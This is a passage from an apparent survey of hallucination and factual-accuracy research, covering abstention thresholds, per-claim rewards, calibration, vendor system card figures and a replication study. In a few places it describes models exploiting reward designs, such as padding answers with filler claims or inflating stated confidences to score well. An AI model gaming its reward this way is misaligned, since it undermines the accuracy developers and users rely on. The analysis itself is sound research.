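*Why language models hallucinate* (2025), OpenAI's blog post about the paper, compares two of the company's 2025 models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The last three columns show points per 100 questions under the threshold rule, calculated from the published percentages.

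| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | t = 0 | t = 0.25 | t = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 22 | 13 | −4 |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24 | −1 | −51 |

On accuracy alone, o4-mini is slightly ahead. Once the penalty for an error exceeds about 0.04 points, which corresponds to a threshold of 4%, gpt-5-thinking-mini is ahead. But gpt-5-thinking-mini was right on only 46% of the questions it attempted, so at any threshold above 46% it would score worse than a model that always abstains. Its hallucination rate is 26% of all questions, or 54% of those it attempted.

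OpenAI argues that adding a few hallucination tests won't help as long as the main scoreboards reward lucky guesses, so those scoreboards need to change. The table shows that accuracy is a poor guide to how often a model makes errors. It doesn't show that accuracy grading caused o4-mini's guessing, since the two models differ in many ways. OpenAI also released the more cautious model despite its lower accuracy, so developers must respond to more than scoreboards.

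### Whether models follow a stated threshold

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) published a revised version of the paper in *Nature* in April, as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. According to Moon's (2026) summary of their case study in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, four frontier models abstained more often as the stated threshold rose, but at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 all four still scored worse than they would have by always abstaining.

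Moon ran a more detailed test on small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using twelve versions from different stages of training and 1,000 short questions. At a threshold of t = 0.75, all twelve scored below zero. Adding one line that told the model to reply with only its answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9, which increases the penalty for wrong answers, changed the abstention rate by less than one percentage point.

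Without the extra line, the higher threshold made abstentions slightly less common. One model made inconsistent decisions on 40% of the questions, such as declining to answer at a low threshold but answering at a higher one, which would never happen if it compared a fixed confidence with the threshold t.

These failures could mean that the models didn't know how confident to be. Moon therefore showed them their own answer, told them the probability that it was correct, and asked whether to give it or abstain. On a scale where 1 means following the rule and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the models averaged 0.04. Small models thus seem unable to apply the rule even when they are told how likely their answer is to be correct. The frontier models in the *Nature* study did respond to the threshold, so stronger models may not have this problem.

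Training could also teach a model to follow the rule. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) uses this reward, with a different threshold in each prompt, and describes why others have found such training hard. One group blamed noisy training when thresholds vary over the full range, and another argued that a single model lacks the capacity to handle every threshold. When Moon trained a 7-billion-parameter model on two thresholds, the model did not consistently follow other thresholds.

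### A price for each claim

A biography isn't simply right or wrong. Kalai and colleagues note that one could count any answer containing a falsehood as an error, as Binary RAR does, but that it would be natural to consider how many errors there are. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, do this in a training method called CURE, which charges a fixed cost c for every claim. An answer with S supported claims out of T gets the reward

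S − cT.

A supported claim therefore adds 1 − c to the reward, and an unsupported one subtracts c. Dividing both by 1 − c gives +1 and −c/(1 − c), which is the rule of Kalai and colleagues applied to each claim, with c as the threshold. Adding a claim with chance q of being supported changes the expected reward by q − c, whatever else the answer contains. The developer sets this threshold and it stays fixed, whereas under plain precision the threshold was the average of the existing claims, which rose each time the model dropped a weak one.

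The table applies the reward to the earlier example of ten claims.

| Claims stated | Expected correct | c = 0.4 | c = 0.6 | c = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 2.83 | 1.63 | 1.03 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 4.48 | 2.48 | 1.48 | **0.73** |
| 6 | 5.18 | 2.78 | **1.58** | 0.68 |
| 7 | 5.78 | 2.98 | **1.58** | 0.53 |
| 8 | 6.28 | **3.08** | 1.48 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 6.78 | 2.78 | 0.78 | −0.72 |

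With a penalty of 0.75, the best answer keeps five claims, and with a penalty of 0.4 it keeps eight. At 0.6, the value in Liu and Wang's main experiments, keeping six claims and keeping seven have the same expected reward because the seventh has exactly a 60% chance of being right. A model that could make forty claims about someone, each with a 90% chance of being right, would do best to make all forty, whereas a reward for precision would give it no reason to make more than one.

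Because the reward is a sum, filler claims increase it even more than they would if the reward were precision. With c = 0.6, each general truth with a 99% chance of being supported adds 0.39, and there is no upper limit. Liu and Wang therefore have a language model grade each output on whether the answer addresses the question, whether its claims are checkable, and whether they match the model's reasoning. If any grade is 0.7 or lower, the output gets −1 regardless of its claims. This should stop an answer that consists of immigration law, but a relevant answer with some padding might well pass.

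On obscure subjects, the model can also lose less by breaking the required format, which gets a flat −1, than by answering. An invented biography with 20 claims, four of them supported, scores 4 − 12 = −8. Making no claims would score 0, provided the grader accepted such a reply.

### What the stated confidences add

CURE also trains the model to list its claims before it answers and to give each a confidence between 0 and 1. In an example about the Haymarket riot, the claim that police killed two demonstrators the day before gets 0.4, while the vaguer claim that they killed several gets 0.95. A program then removes all claims below 0.8. The model writes its answer from the remaining claims and prints the confidence beside each one.

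The table shows Llama-3.1-8B's precision after three stages of training. The first teaches the format and relevance, the second corrects the confidences, and only the last uses the reward S − 0.6T.

| Benchmark | Format and relevance | Confidence | Priced claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| FactBench | 78.1% | 82.5% | 84.4% |
| LongFact | 83.7% | 89.8% | 90.2% |
| Biographies | 49.2% | 64.7% | 65.9% |

Penalizing wrong claims added at most two points. Most of the gain came from training the confidence scores, probably because the 0.8 cut-off then removed more wrong claims. The experiment is therefore better evidence for filtering by confidence than for penalizing wrong claims.

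Liu and Wang report that CURE improves greatly on the reward of Chen and colleagues, including a 39.9% relative gain in precision on biographies, from 47.1% to 65.9%. The comparison is uneven because they took the 47.1% from the earlier paper instead of testing its model themselves. Before training, Llama-3.1-8B had a precision of 45.7% on biographies in their tests but 25.9% in those of Chen and colleagues, likely in part because the two groups' checks differed. From each group's own starting point, precision rose by 20 points with CURE and by 21 with the earlier reward.

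The effect on detail is less clear. Liu and Wang measured recall on FactRBench, a separate benchmark with reference facts, and found that it stayed close to the original model's. The precision and recall figures therefore come from different questions, and without claim counts one can't tell how many correct claims the cut-off removed from the biographies. Liu and Wang also found that a penalty of 1.0 made the model too cautious, because a correct claim then earns nothing and a wrong one loses a point, which makes silence the safest choice.

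### A checklist of what the model can say

With a per-claim penalty, every supported fact earns the same reward. In September 2025, Li and colleagues, who ran the FActScore reward experiments described earlier, proposed KLCF, a method that also specifies which facts an answer should contain. It takes those facts from the model itself, so that training doesn't require knowledge the model lacks.

For each training question, they sampled eight answers from the base model, extracted the claims and checked them against a copy of Wikipedia. The supported claims, minus duplicates and unimportant ones, became the checklist. They also trained a small model on the supported and refuted claims to estimate whether a new claim is true. This is a kind of self-assessment, because the small model learns which of the base model's claims tend to be reliable.

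A new answer can agree with a checklist item, contradict it or leave it out. Recall is the share of all items that the answer agrees with, and checklist precision is the same share counting only the items it addresses. The truthfulness score is the average estimate over all the answer's claims. The best setting weighted recall and checklist precision at ¼ each and truthfulness at ½. Smaller terms reward general quality and penalise excessive length.

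To see what these weights favour, suppose that the ten claims in the example correspond to ten checklist items, that a wrong claim contradicts its item, and that the truthfulness model estimates every chance correctly. The expected factual reward is then

¼ · S/10 + ¾ · S/T.

The score peaks at 0.784 with five claims, compared with 0.760 for one and 0.678 for all ten. The checklist makes five claims better than one, but only by a small margin, and without a recall term the best answer would again be a single claim.

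The table shows results for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, trained either from its base version or from the version fine-tuned on DeepSeek's R1. The last two columns are estimates for LongFact, calculated from average precision and recall, with K = 64.

| Starting model and reward | FActScore | LongFact precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, none | 46.8% | 68.5% | about 39 | about 18 |
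| Base, FActScore | 54.8% | 69.0% | about 41 | about 18 |
| Base, KLCF | 61.2% | 70.4% | about 50 | about 21 |
| Fine-tuned, none | 48.7% | 76.0% | about 26 | about 8 |
| Fine-tuned, FActScore and number of claims | 53.9% | 75.7% | about 42 | about 13 |
| Fine-tuned, KLCF | 55.7% | 78.3% | about 43 | about 12 |

On LongFact, KLCF mainly made answers more detailed. Starting from the base model, it added about ten correct claims and three wrong ones per answer, so precision hardly changed. Starting from the fine-tuned model, it did only slightly better than a reward that combined FActScore with the number of claims. The judge preferred KLCF's answers to the base model's 95% of the time, but a base model is easy to beat because it hasn't been trained as an assistant. Against the fine-tuned starting model, KLCF's win rate was 79%.

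Li and colleagues show the effect of each part more clearly by changing the weights. The results below start from the base model. LongWiki is a set of questions drawn from Wikipedia articles.

| Weights: recall, checklist precision, truthfulness | LongWiki precision | LongWiki recall | Factory win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 43.5% | 66.1% | – |
| ⅓, ⅔, 0 | 42.4% | 67.8% | 81.5% |
| ¼, ¼, ½ | 55.2% | 68.1% | 65.5% |
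| 0, ⅓, ⅔ | 67.9% | 43.4% | 22.9% |
| 0, 0, 1 | 72.4% | 36.9% | 15.3% |

Truthfulness alone gave by far the highest precision, but it cut supported claims from about 21 to 12 per answer, a loss of detail that rewarding plain precision can cause. The judge strongly preferred the untrained model to this one. The checklist alone kept the detail and the judge's approval but did not improve precision. The judge's preference for the trained models fell steadily as LongWiki precision rose, even between the two settings with nearly equal recall.

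The method can't add knowledge, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that the base model's gaps and mistakes limit it. A fact that the base model never stated in eight attempts won't be on the checklist, so there is no penalty for leaving it out.

### Marking each step before answering

*Only Say What You Know*, from May 2026, uses examples rather than a factual reward to teach a model to label each step of its reasoning as reliable or unreliable and to build its answer from the reliable steps. The researchers had a model reason about 5,000 questions and answer them, then checked the claims in every step with VeriScore. They labelled a step reliable if the share of its claims that were supported reached a threshold. Thresholds of around 0.4 to 0.5 gave the best results. GPT-5 then rewrote each answer, keeping what came from reliable steps and softening or removing the rest. The model learned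 to imitate the labelled reasoning and the rewritten answers.

In a sample of 1,000 answers, the rewriting raised precision from 68% to 80%, and 96% of the rewritten answers added nothing new. The threshold has the same justification as the one Kalai and colleagues propose. If a correct statement adds value u₁ and a wrong one subtracts u₂, including a statement raises the expected value when its chance of being right exceeds u₂/(u₁ + u₂). A threshold of 0.4 thus implies that a wrong statement subtracts two thirds as much as a correct one adds, which is fairly lenient.

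This study is the source of the F1@K scores given earlier for Binary RAR and for the continuous reward of Chen and colleagues. The table splits those scores into precision and recall. In the last row for Qwen3-8B, the model also learned from corrections that a larger model made to its output.

| Model and training | Precision | Recall | F1@K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, none | 60.2% | 79.4% | 65.6 |
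| … continuous reward | 60.3% | 78.0% | 65.2 |
| … Binary RAR | 62.7% | 76.2% | 65.8 |
| … labelled steps | 70.8% | 73.1% | 69.1 |
| … labelled steps and larger model | 69.7% | 76.8% | 70.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, none | 62.9% | 67.7% | 61.5 |
| … continuous reward | 63.0% | 80.6% | 68.0 |
| … Binary RAR | 62.6% | 81.0% | 68.1 |
| … labelled steps | 70.4% | 79.0% | 71.8 |

Labelled steps raised precision by 8 to 11 points in both models. Recall fell by 6 points in Qwen3-8B and rose by 11 in Llama-3.1-8B. In the same study, models trained to refuse whole questions when unsure did far worse, with an F1@K of 30 for Qwen3-8B and 24 for Llama-3.1-8B, because a refusal also leaves out claims the model would have got right.

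Both rewards look weaker in this comparison than in their original tests. The continuous reward raised Llama-3.1-8B's precision by 23 points in Chen and colleagues' tests, but by only 0.1 points here. Binary RAR originally cut Qwen3-8B's long-form hallucination rate from 62% to 38%, but here it raised precision by only 2.4 points. The researchers who ran the comparison used their own training questions and checker, so they may not have reproduced either method at its best. The evidence that labelled steps improve on an untrained model is therefore stronger than the evidence that they improve on the rewards.

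The study reports recall rather than the number of claims, and recall counts supported claims only up to K, the median number of supported claims. Answers from the three Qwen models became 56 to 63% shorter, but for Qwen3-8B the published precision and recall would imply only about a fifth fewer claims. Much of the deleted text may have contained no checkable claims. A long answer could also have lost many correct claims above K without any fall in recall.

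### Keeping the claim and stating the doubt

A model can also keep an uncertain claim and indicate how uncertain it is. Band and colleagues trained a model to do this in 2024. They call a text linguistically calibrated if its readers can form probabilities that match how often things turn out to be true. In training, a simulated reader used the model's text to forecast the answers to related questions, and they rewarded the model when those forecasts were accurate.

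Such rewards rely on scoring rules that make honesty the best policy. Suppose a reader ends up assigning a claim the probability r and the penalty is the squared error, known as the Brier score. If the claim's true chance is p, the expected penalty is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r²,

which is lowest at r = p. For a claim with a 30% chance, conveying a probability of 0.3 costs 0.21 on average, while conveying certainty costs 0.70. Leaving the claim out doesn't avoid the penalty, because the reader still has to forecast the answer and now has less to go on. Precision, by contrast, gives a model no reason to state a doubtful claim unless the checker is lenient towards hedges.

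Liu and Wang tried adding a Brier term to CURE's reward for claims, so that one online run would train both accuracy and confidence. About 95% of the stated confidences rose above 0.9. Most claims were correct as training progressed, so stating high confidence on everything became an easy way to score well. Different answers to the same question also contained different claims, so comparisons between them depended mostly on the number of correct claims. Liu and Wang got better results by using DPO on pairs with the same claims but different confidences, and by excluding the confidence text from later training on accuracy.

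Even then, the confidences were only moderately informative. In CURE's answers on FactBench, a randomly chosen correct claim had a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 67% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. On biographies, the stated confidence was off by 19 percentage points on average, compared with 12 points for estimates from the original model's word probabilities.

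Other models have a similar problem. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) measured this average gap in four models and found that it was 16 to 27 points for confidence stated in words or numbers. For the models' internal probabilities, it was 3 to 11 points after the researchers recalibrated them from outside. Internal probabilities can thus contain better information about a model's reliability than its stated confidence does. Kalai and colleagues also warn that explicit probabilities can sound unnatural, as when a model replies that it is 1/365 certain of someone's birthday.

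### Letting the user choose

Kalai and colleagues let users choose how cautious a model should be by stating a threshold in the prompt, but they designed this mainly for questions with a single right answer. *Factuality on Demand* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extends the choice to long answers, because a medical question calls for more caution than brainstorming. In its task, Factuality-Controlled Generation, the prompt requests a level of factuality as a percentage, and the model should give as much information as it can at that level.

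The training data came from biographies that Mistral-7B wrote of 500 people. GPT-4 split each biography into facts, and Mistral estimated the probability that each fact was true. The program then removed the least certain facts one by one until the precision of the rest reached the target, and GPT-4 joined the remaining facts into a paragraph. Repeating this for targets from 10% to 100% gave about 3,300 training examples. The table shows how often biographies of 183 other people met the requested precision.

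| Method | 80% requested | 90% requested | 100% requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| No request in the prompt | 15.9% | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Request in the prompt, no training | 14.8% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| Request in the prompt, with training | 18.7% | 12.6% | 23.6% |

Asking Mistral for more certain information didn't work. Training helped, most clearly at the 100% target, but at every level more than three quarters of the answers still missed the target. The strictest request succeeded most often, probably because the model wrote much less at 100%, and an answer with only a few facts is more likely to contain no errors.

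The prompt is ambiguous. It asks for information that the model is, say, 80% confident in, which suggests a minimum for each claim, but the training data apply the minimum to the whole answer. In the ten-claim example, requiring 80% confidence in each claim keeps five claims, while requiring an expected precision of at least 80% for the whole answer allows seven, including one with a 60% chance of being right. A patient asking about drug doses would probably want the minimum to apply to each claim.

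Gong and colleagues conclude that training improves the balance between accuracy and information. Their introduction describes informativeness as the amount of supported content, but their definition of the measure counts all facts in an answer, right or wrong. This makes little difference between answers of equal precision, because the one with more facts also has more correct facts. When precision differs, counting invented details as information exaggerates how much a reader loses by asking for a stricter level.

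Users could also control the level through a filter outside the model, such as CURE's cut-off of 0.8, which can be changed without retraining. When Moon applied such a filter to short answers, raising the threshold could never produce more answers, whereas the models themselves had sometimes given more answers at higher thresholds. But the filter depends on well-calibrated confidences. When Moon calibrated it on general trivia and then applied it to PopQA's questions, it scored worse at a threshold of 0.75 than giving the models the option to abstain.

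## What AI companies report about their released models, 2025 to 2026

In most of the experiments so far, researchers trained small open models and published the rewards they used. AI companies say much less about how they reward their commercial models, but with a major release they usually publish a system card, which describes how they tested the model. OpenAI and Anthropic report error rates in their cards, but they less often report how much correct content the answers contain.

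### Right and wrong claims in ChatGPT's answers

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) covers two main models. The faster one, gpt-5-main, succeeded GPT-4o, and gpt-5-thinking, which reasons before it answers, succeeded o3. OpenAI tested all four models on prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations and let them browse the web. It charts the number of correct claims per answer beside the error rates. The last column of the table is an estimate of the number of wrong claims per answer, C · h/(1 − h), where C is the number of correct claims and h is the share of claims that are wrong.

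| Model | Claims with an error | Answers with a major error | Correct claims per answer | Wrong claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 | about 1.0 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 | about 0.6 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 | about 1.1 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 | about 0.3 |

gpt-5-main and gpt-5-thinking both made fewer correct claims than their predecessors, but their wrong claims fell by a much larger percentage. Correct claims fell by 13% and wrong claims by 38% from GPT-4o to gpt-5-main. Correct claims fell by 6% and wrong claims by 70% from o3 to gpt-5-thinking.

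gpt-5-main looks less impressive in absolute numbers. Its answers had 0.9 fewer correct claims than GPT-4o's and only about 0.4 fewer wrong ones, so it lost more than two correct claims for each error it avoided. Cutting GPT-4o's answers to the same length at random would have done little worse, leaving about 5.7 correct claims and 0.8 wrong ones. Under Liu and Wang's reward with a penalty of 0.6 per claim, gpt-5-main would score slightly below GPT-4o (2.0 against 2.1), while gpt-5-thinking would score above o3 (2.7 against 2.4).

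But that reward treats all errors as equally bad, and the share of answers with a major error nearly halved from GPT-4o to gpt-5-main. The counts also don't show whether readers would have wanted the correct claims that disappeared. OpenAI's text covers only the lower error rates, and the drop in correct claims appears only in the chart.

A language model with web access did the grading. To check the grader, OpenAI had people independently judge the claims the grader had extracted, and they agreed with it on 75% of them. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and found that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the people did. This is plausible, since the crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' study missed most factual errors.

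The grader and the people disagreed on a quarter of the claims, which is a lot when the published error rates are between 4.5% and 13%. If each had marked 10% of claims as wrong, they could have disagreed on at most 20%. The claims in this check were therefore probably more error-prone than usual, and we can't infer much from the 75% agreement about how accurate the published rates are. The comparison between models is probably more reliable than the rates, because the same grader judged all four.

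OpenAI also used prompts from LongFact and FActScore, which call for longer answers. As the grader, o3 listed the claims in each answer that were relevant to the prompt, to exclude filler. It then checked them in batches of ten with a browsing tool and marked each as true, false or unsure. gpt-5-thinking made less than a fifth as many factual errors as o3, whether or not the models could browse. OpenAI reports only error rates for this test, so the drop in errors could partly reflect less detailed answers.

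The two larger models got slightly more of SimpleQA's short questions right than their predecessors did, and fewer wrong, when answering without the web. gpt-5-thinking got 55% right and 40% wrong, compared with 54% and 46% for o3, and gpt-5-main got 46% right and 47% wrong, compared with 44% and 52% for GPT-4o. Only gpt-5-thinking-mini, discussed earlier, got slightly fewer questions right than its predecessor while making far fewer errors.

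These figures describe outcomes, not the rewards OpenAI used in training. OpenAI states in the card that it scored answers for sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and used the score as a reward, but about factual errors it says only that reducing them was a focus of training. The drop in correct claims could come from a reward for factual accuracy, a deliberate preference for shorter answers, or an unrelated change.

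### Error rates without a count of correct claims

A year later, OpenAI's published text gave readers less to work with. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) describes new ChatGPT versions of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna. OpenAI tested them on three sets of difficult prompts:

- conversations that call for many facts
- conversations in which users had flagged factual errors by earlier models
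- medical, legal and financial questions

For each set, OpenAI measured the share of claims with an error and the share of answers with at least one error. Sol's error rates were roughly 60% lower than those of GPT-5.5 Instant on all three sets. Luna's were over 60% lower on the set of medical, legal and financial questions and roughly 30% lower on the other two sets. OpenAI does not give the number of correct claims in the text.

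Very different answers can produce the same 60% reduction in error rate. Suppose an older model's answers have, on average, 20 correct claims and 5 wrong ones, an error rate of 20%. A newer model with an error rate of 8% could give 20 correct claims and 1.7 wrong ones, or 8 correct claims and 0.7 wrong ones. Most readers would prefer the first of these results to the older model's answers, but the second omits more than half of the correct claims.

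The share of answers that contain an error gives some indication of how long the answers are. If errors were independent, about 84% of the longer answers in this example would contain at least one, compared with 52% of the shorter ones. But a model's errors probably cluster in answers on subjects it knows badly, which makes estimates of length based on this share unreliable.

The hallucination section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) covers only conversations that users had flagged. OpenAI measured how often an answer contained any error and how often it repeated the error the user had flagged. GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and was much less likely to repeat the flagged ones. A model can improve on both measures by making fewer claims, for the same reason that an all-or-nothing reward favors short answers.

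### Health answers that became shorter

The health sections of the same documents contain better evidence about content. HealthBench is a set of health conversations in which a grader compares each answer with a rubric of criteria written by physicians. The rubric partly serves as the reference list that most open-ended questions lack, so an answer that omits important details loses points.

A long answer has more chances to meet the criteria, and OpenAI acknowledges that length can raise scores without making answers more useful. Its researchers therefore ran several models at different verbosity settings and estimated how much the score rises with length. For every 500 characters above 2,000, they subtract 2.99 points out of 100 on HealthBench and 1.47 on HealthBench Professional, which covers clinicians' use of models. They add points at the same rate for answers under 2,000 characters.

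In the August update, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 56.6 on HealthBench Professional with answers averaging 2,894 characters. The deduction is 894/500 × 1.47, or 2.6 points, leaving an adjusted score of 54.0.

This takes away the average advantage of longer answers, which human raters also tend to prefer. However, it charges the same for 500 characters of useful advice as for 500 characters of padding. The unadjusted score and the mean length, which OpenAI prints alongside, are therefore just as informative. The table shows all three for HealthBench, from the GPT-6 Astra card. (GPT-5.6 Sol's figures differ from those in the August update, probably because that document tested a separate ChatGPT version.)

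| Model | Mean length (characters) | Unadjusted score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,764 | 55.6 | 57.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,760 | 56.9 | 58.3 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 977 | 47.1 | 53.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1,930 | 55.4 | 55.8 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 1,255 | 50.0 | 54.5 |

GPT-6 Astra's health answers were as long as GPT-5.6 Sol's and scored slightly higher, so this comparison gives no sign that Astra became more accurate by saying less.

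The results for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which OpenAI added to the card later in September, look more like a tradeoff. Both models made substantially fewer factual errors in the flagged conversations than the GPT-5.6 models of the same name. But their HealthBench answers were about 45% and 35% shorter, and their unadjusted scores fell by 8.5 and 5.4 points. OpenAI says the scores fell because the shorter answers covered fewer of the details in the rubrics. Adjusted for length, the scores fell by only 3.8 and 1.3 points. However, the answers were shorter than those OpenAI had used to calibrate the adjustment, so the up to six points it added are uncertain.

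The missing details may not have been the most important ones. On HealthBench Consensus, which uses only criteria that several physicians agreed on, both models scored slightly higher than their predecessors, even before the adjustment. The factual errors and the health scores come from different conversations, so the card doesn't show whether shorter answers caused the lower error rate.

### Right answers minus wrong ones

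Anthropic's measure of factual accuracy makes this kind of tradeoff easier to see, although only for short questions. Its *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers a single model that the company released with two levels of safeguards. The model answered factual questions without web access, and each answer counted as correct, incorrect or an abstention. The net score is the share of correct answers minus the share of incorrect ones. A wrong answer therefore lowers the score as much as a right one raises it, which is the rule of Kalai and colleagues with a threshold of 0.5.

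Mythos 5.1 had a net score of 0.57, higher than every other Claude model except the earlier Mythos 5. It scored slightly below Mythos 5, but the difference was within the margin of error. Since the three shares add up to 1, at most 78.5% of Mythos 5.1's answers were correct and at most 21.5% were incorrect.

Anthropic also breaks the score down by grade and reports that Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave more correct and more incorrect answers. Their net scores are almost equal, so Mythos 5.1 must have given about one additional wrong answer for each additional right one. A user who wants as many right answers as possible would prefer Mythos 5.1, but Mythos 5 would be clearly better at a threshold of 0.75, where each error subtracts three points.

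The grades don't reflect how confidently a model words its answer, so a wrong answer counts as incorrect even if the model said "probably". In the July 2026 card for another model, Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reported a surprising number of cases where the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure of.

### Leading AA-Omniscience with a high hallucination rate

Anthropic took its questions from AA-Omniscience, a benchmark by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks AI models. Jackson, Keating and colleagues designed it to measure both what a model knows and whether it abstains when it doesn't know (*AA-Omniscience*, 2025). When the benchmark launched in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer a difficult question correctly.

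Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a version from October 2026 that leaves out questions that had become too easy, reports three measures. Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly. The net score is the same as in Anthropic's card but multiplied by 100, so it ranges from −100 to 100. The hallucination rate is

incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted).

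Artificial Analysis calculates its hallucination rate only over the questions a model didn't answer correctly, while OpenAI's rate for SimpleQA divides by all questions. On SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking got 40% of questions wrong and declined 5%, so its rate is 40% by OpenAI's definition but would be about 89% by Artificial Analysis' definition.

Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy on the new version, but Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score. Two published figures for each model are enough to estimate its other figures.

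| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Partial or declined | Net score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | about 59% | about 5% | about 37% | 54 | 11% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | about 22% | about 10% | 46 | about 69% |

Fable 5.1 ranks third on net score although it gives a wrong answer instead of abstaining on more than two thirds of the questions it doesn't get right. A model that answered every question and got 80% right would come first with a net score of 60, above Gemini 4 Carbon's, but its hallucination rate would be 100%, the worst possible, because it never abstained on the other 20%. The net score depends on how many errors a model makes, and a model that answers most questions correctly can make only a few.

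A model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of zero and a net score of zero. On an earlier version of the page, Artificial Analysis listed the small model MiniCPM5-1B with the lowest hallucination rate, 1%. A model that knows very little can therefore have a low hallucination rate, just as a biography with one claim can have high factual precision.

Gemini 4 Carbon's lead also depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. Fable 5.1 gives about 9 more correct answers and 17 more incorrect ones per 100 questions, so it would score higher if the penalty were less than about half a point. Artificial Analysis combines the measures differently in its overall Intelligence Index, where accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10% and the non-hallucination rate for another 5%, according to Raschka in *AA Intelligence Index*. With these weights, a model with Gemini 4 Carbon's results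 would gain from attempting one more question only if its chance of being right were above about 58%, compared with 50% under the net score.

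## Five methods re-run under the same conditions, October 2026

Nearly all the gains from new training methods described so far were reported by the researchers who designed the method, and most groups used their own starting model, prompts and checker. In October 2026, Amatya and colleagues published an independent re-run of five methods. Earlier sections described three of them: FLAME, which adds precision pairs for fact-seeking prompts; FactAlign, which trains on F1@100 and sentence labels; and Chen and colleagues' reward for precision, detail and relevance, which Amatya and colleagues call FactGRPO. The other two, KnowRL and FAITH, train on short questions with a known answer.

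The researchers first repeated each of the five methods in a set-up close to the original. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B with each method and ran the same tests on the resulting models. None of the published results replicated in full, and no method made the model substantially more factual on the shared tests.

### The rewards of KnowRL and FAITH

Ren, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *KnowRL*, argue that reasoning models hallucinate partly because their training rewards the final answer without checking the reasoning. Their method uses GRPO with a reward of +2 for a correct answer, +1 for an explicit refusal and −1 for a wrong answer. A format term adds or subtracts 1, and a wrong answer can earn back some reward if the facts in the model's reasoning are supported.

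If p is the chance of being right, attempting an answer earns 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1 points on average. Refusing earns 1 point, which is more whenever p is below two thirds. Subtracting 1 from each reward gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for a refusal and −2 for a wrong answer, which matches Kalai and colleagues' rule with a threshold of 2/3. The credit for sound reasoning lowers this threshold, but to no less than one half if the credit is at most one point. Small models get about 2% of SimpleQA's questions right, so a small model that maximized this reward would refuse almost every question on that test.

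*FAITH* (Dong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adds a description of the model's own knowledge to the prompt. It samples six answers to each training question. The model counts as having the knowledge if at least one answer is correct, and as "honest" if all six mean the same thing. These two tests give four possible states. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for any other, with +2, +1, −1 or −2 added depending on the state. Training uses proximal policy optimization (PPO), an online method older than GRPO.

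The state is a property of the question, so the second part of the reward is the same for every answer to it. When the state is worth +2, a correct answer earns 3 and a wrong one earns 2. When it is worth −2, they earn −1 and −2. Adding a constant to the rewards of all answers to a prompt does not affect the ideal outcome of training, so only the one point for being correct matters. Under the published formula, a refusal earns the same as a wrong answer, although Amatya and colleagues describe FAITH as rewarding appropriate refusals. The reward model that Dong and colleagues trained to apply the formula may deviate from it.

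The reward also accounts for little of the published gains. Dong and colleagues define precision as the share of questions within the model's knowledge that it answers correctly. Averaged over four question sets, the precision of Llama 3 8B was 62.7% after ordinary fine-tuning and 70.9% after fine-tuning with the state in the prompt. PPO raised it to 72.1%, and a further model that corrects answers using Wikipedia raised it to 72.7%. The reward therefore contributed 1.2 points of the total 10-point gain.

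### Published and repeated results

Each arrow in the table points from the comparison model to the trained model. FLAME's win rate is measured against its comparison model, which had ordinary preference training.

| Method and measure | Published | Re-run |
|---|---|---|
| FLAME, precision in biographies | 42.3% → 47.9% | 51.6% → 54.2% |
| FLAME, AlpacaEval win rate | 51.2% | 37.7% |
| FactAlign, released Llama 3 8B, F1@100 | +7.3 | +2.7 |
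| FactAlign, retrained Gemma 2B, F1@100 | +24.8 | −2.6 |
| KnowRL, released model, SimpleQA accuracy without refusals | 1.9% → 4.6% | 2.0% → 5.7% |
| FactGRPO, precision in biographies | 25.9% → 47.1% | 35.8% → 36.9% |
| FactGRPO, supported claims per biography | 10.3 → 14.8 | 12.1 → 10.9 |
| FAITH, precision gained through PPO | +1.2 | +0.3 |

FactAlign's released model provides the clearest confirmation. On 190 LongFact prompts, its answers averaged 32.4 supported claims, up from 30.5 for the model it started from, and 12.0 unsupported claims, down from 14.7. The total number of claims hardly changed, so a change in length doesn't explain the improvement. Amatya and colleagues had to use a regenerated version of LongFact that lowers every score by about 19 points, so the size of the gain is hard to compare with the published one.

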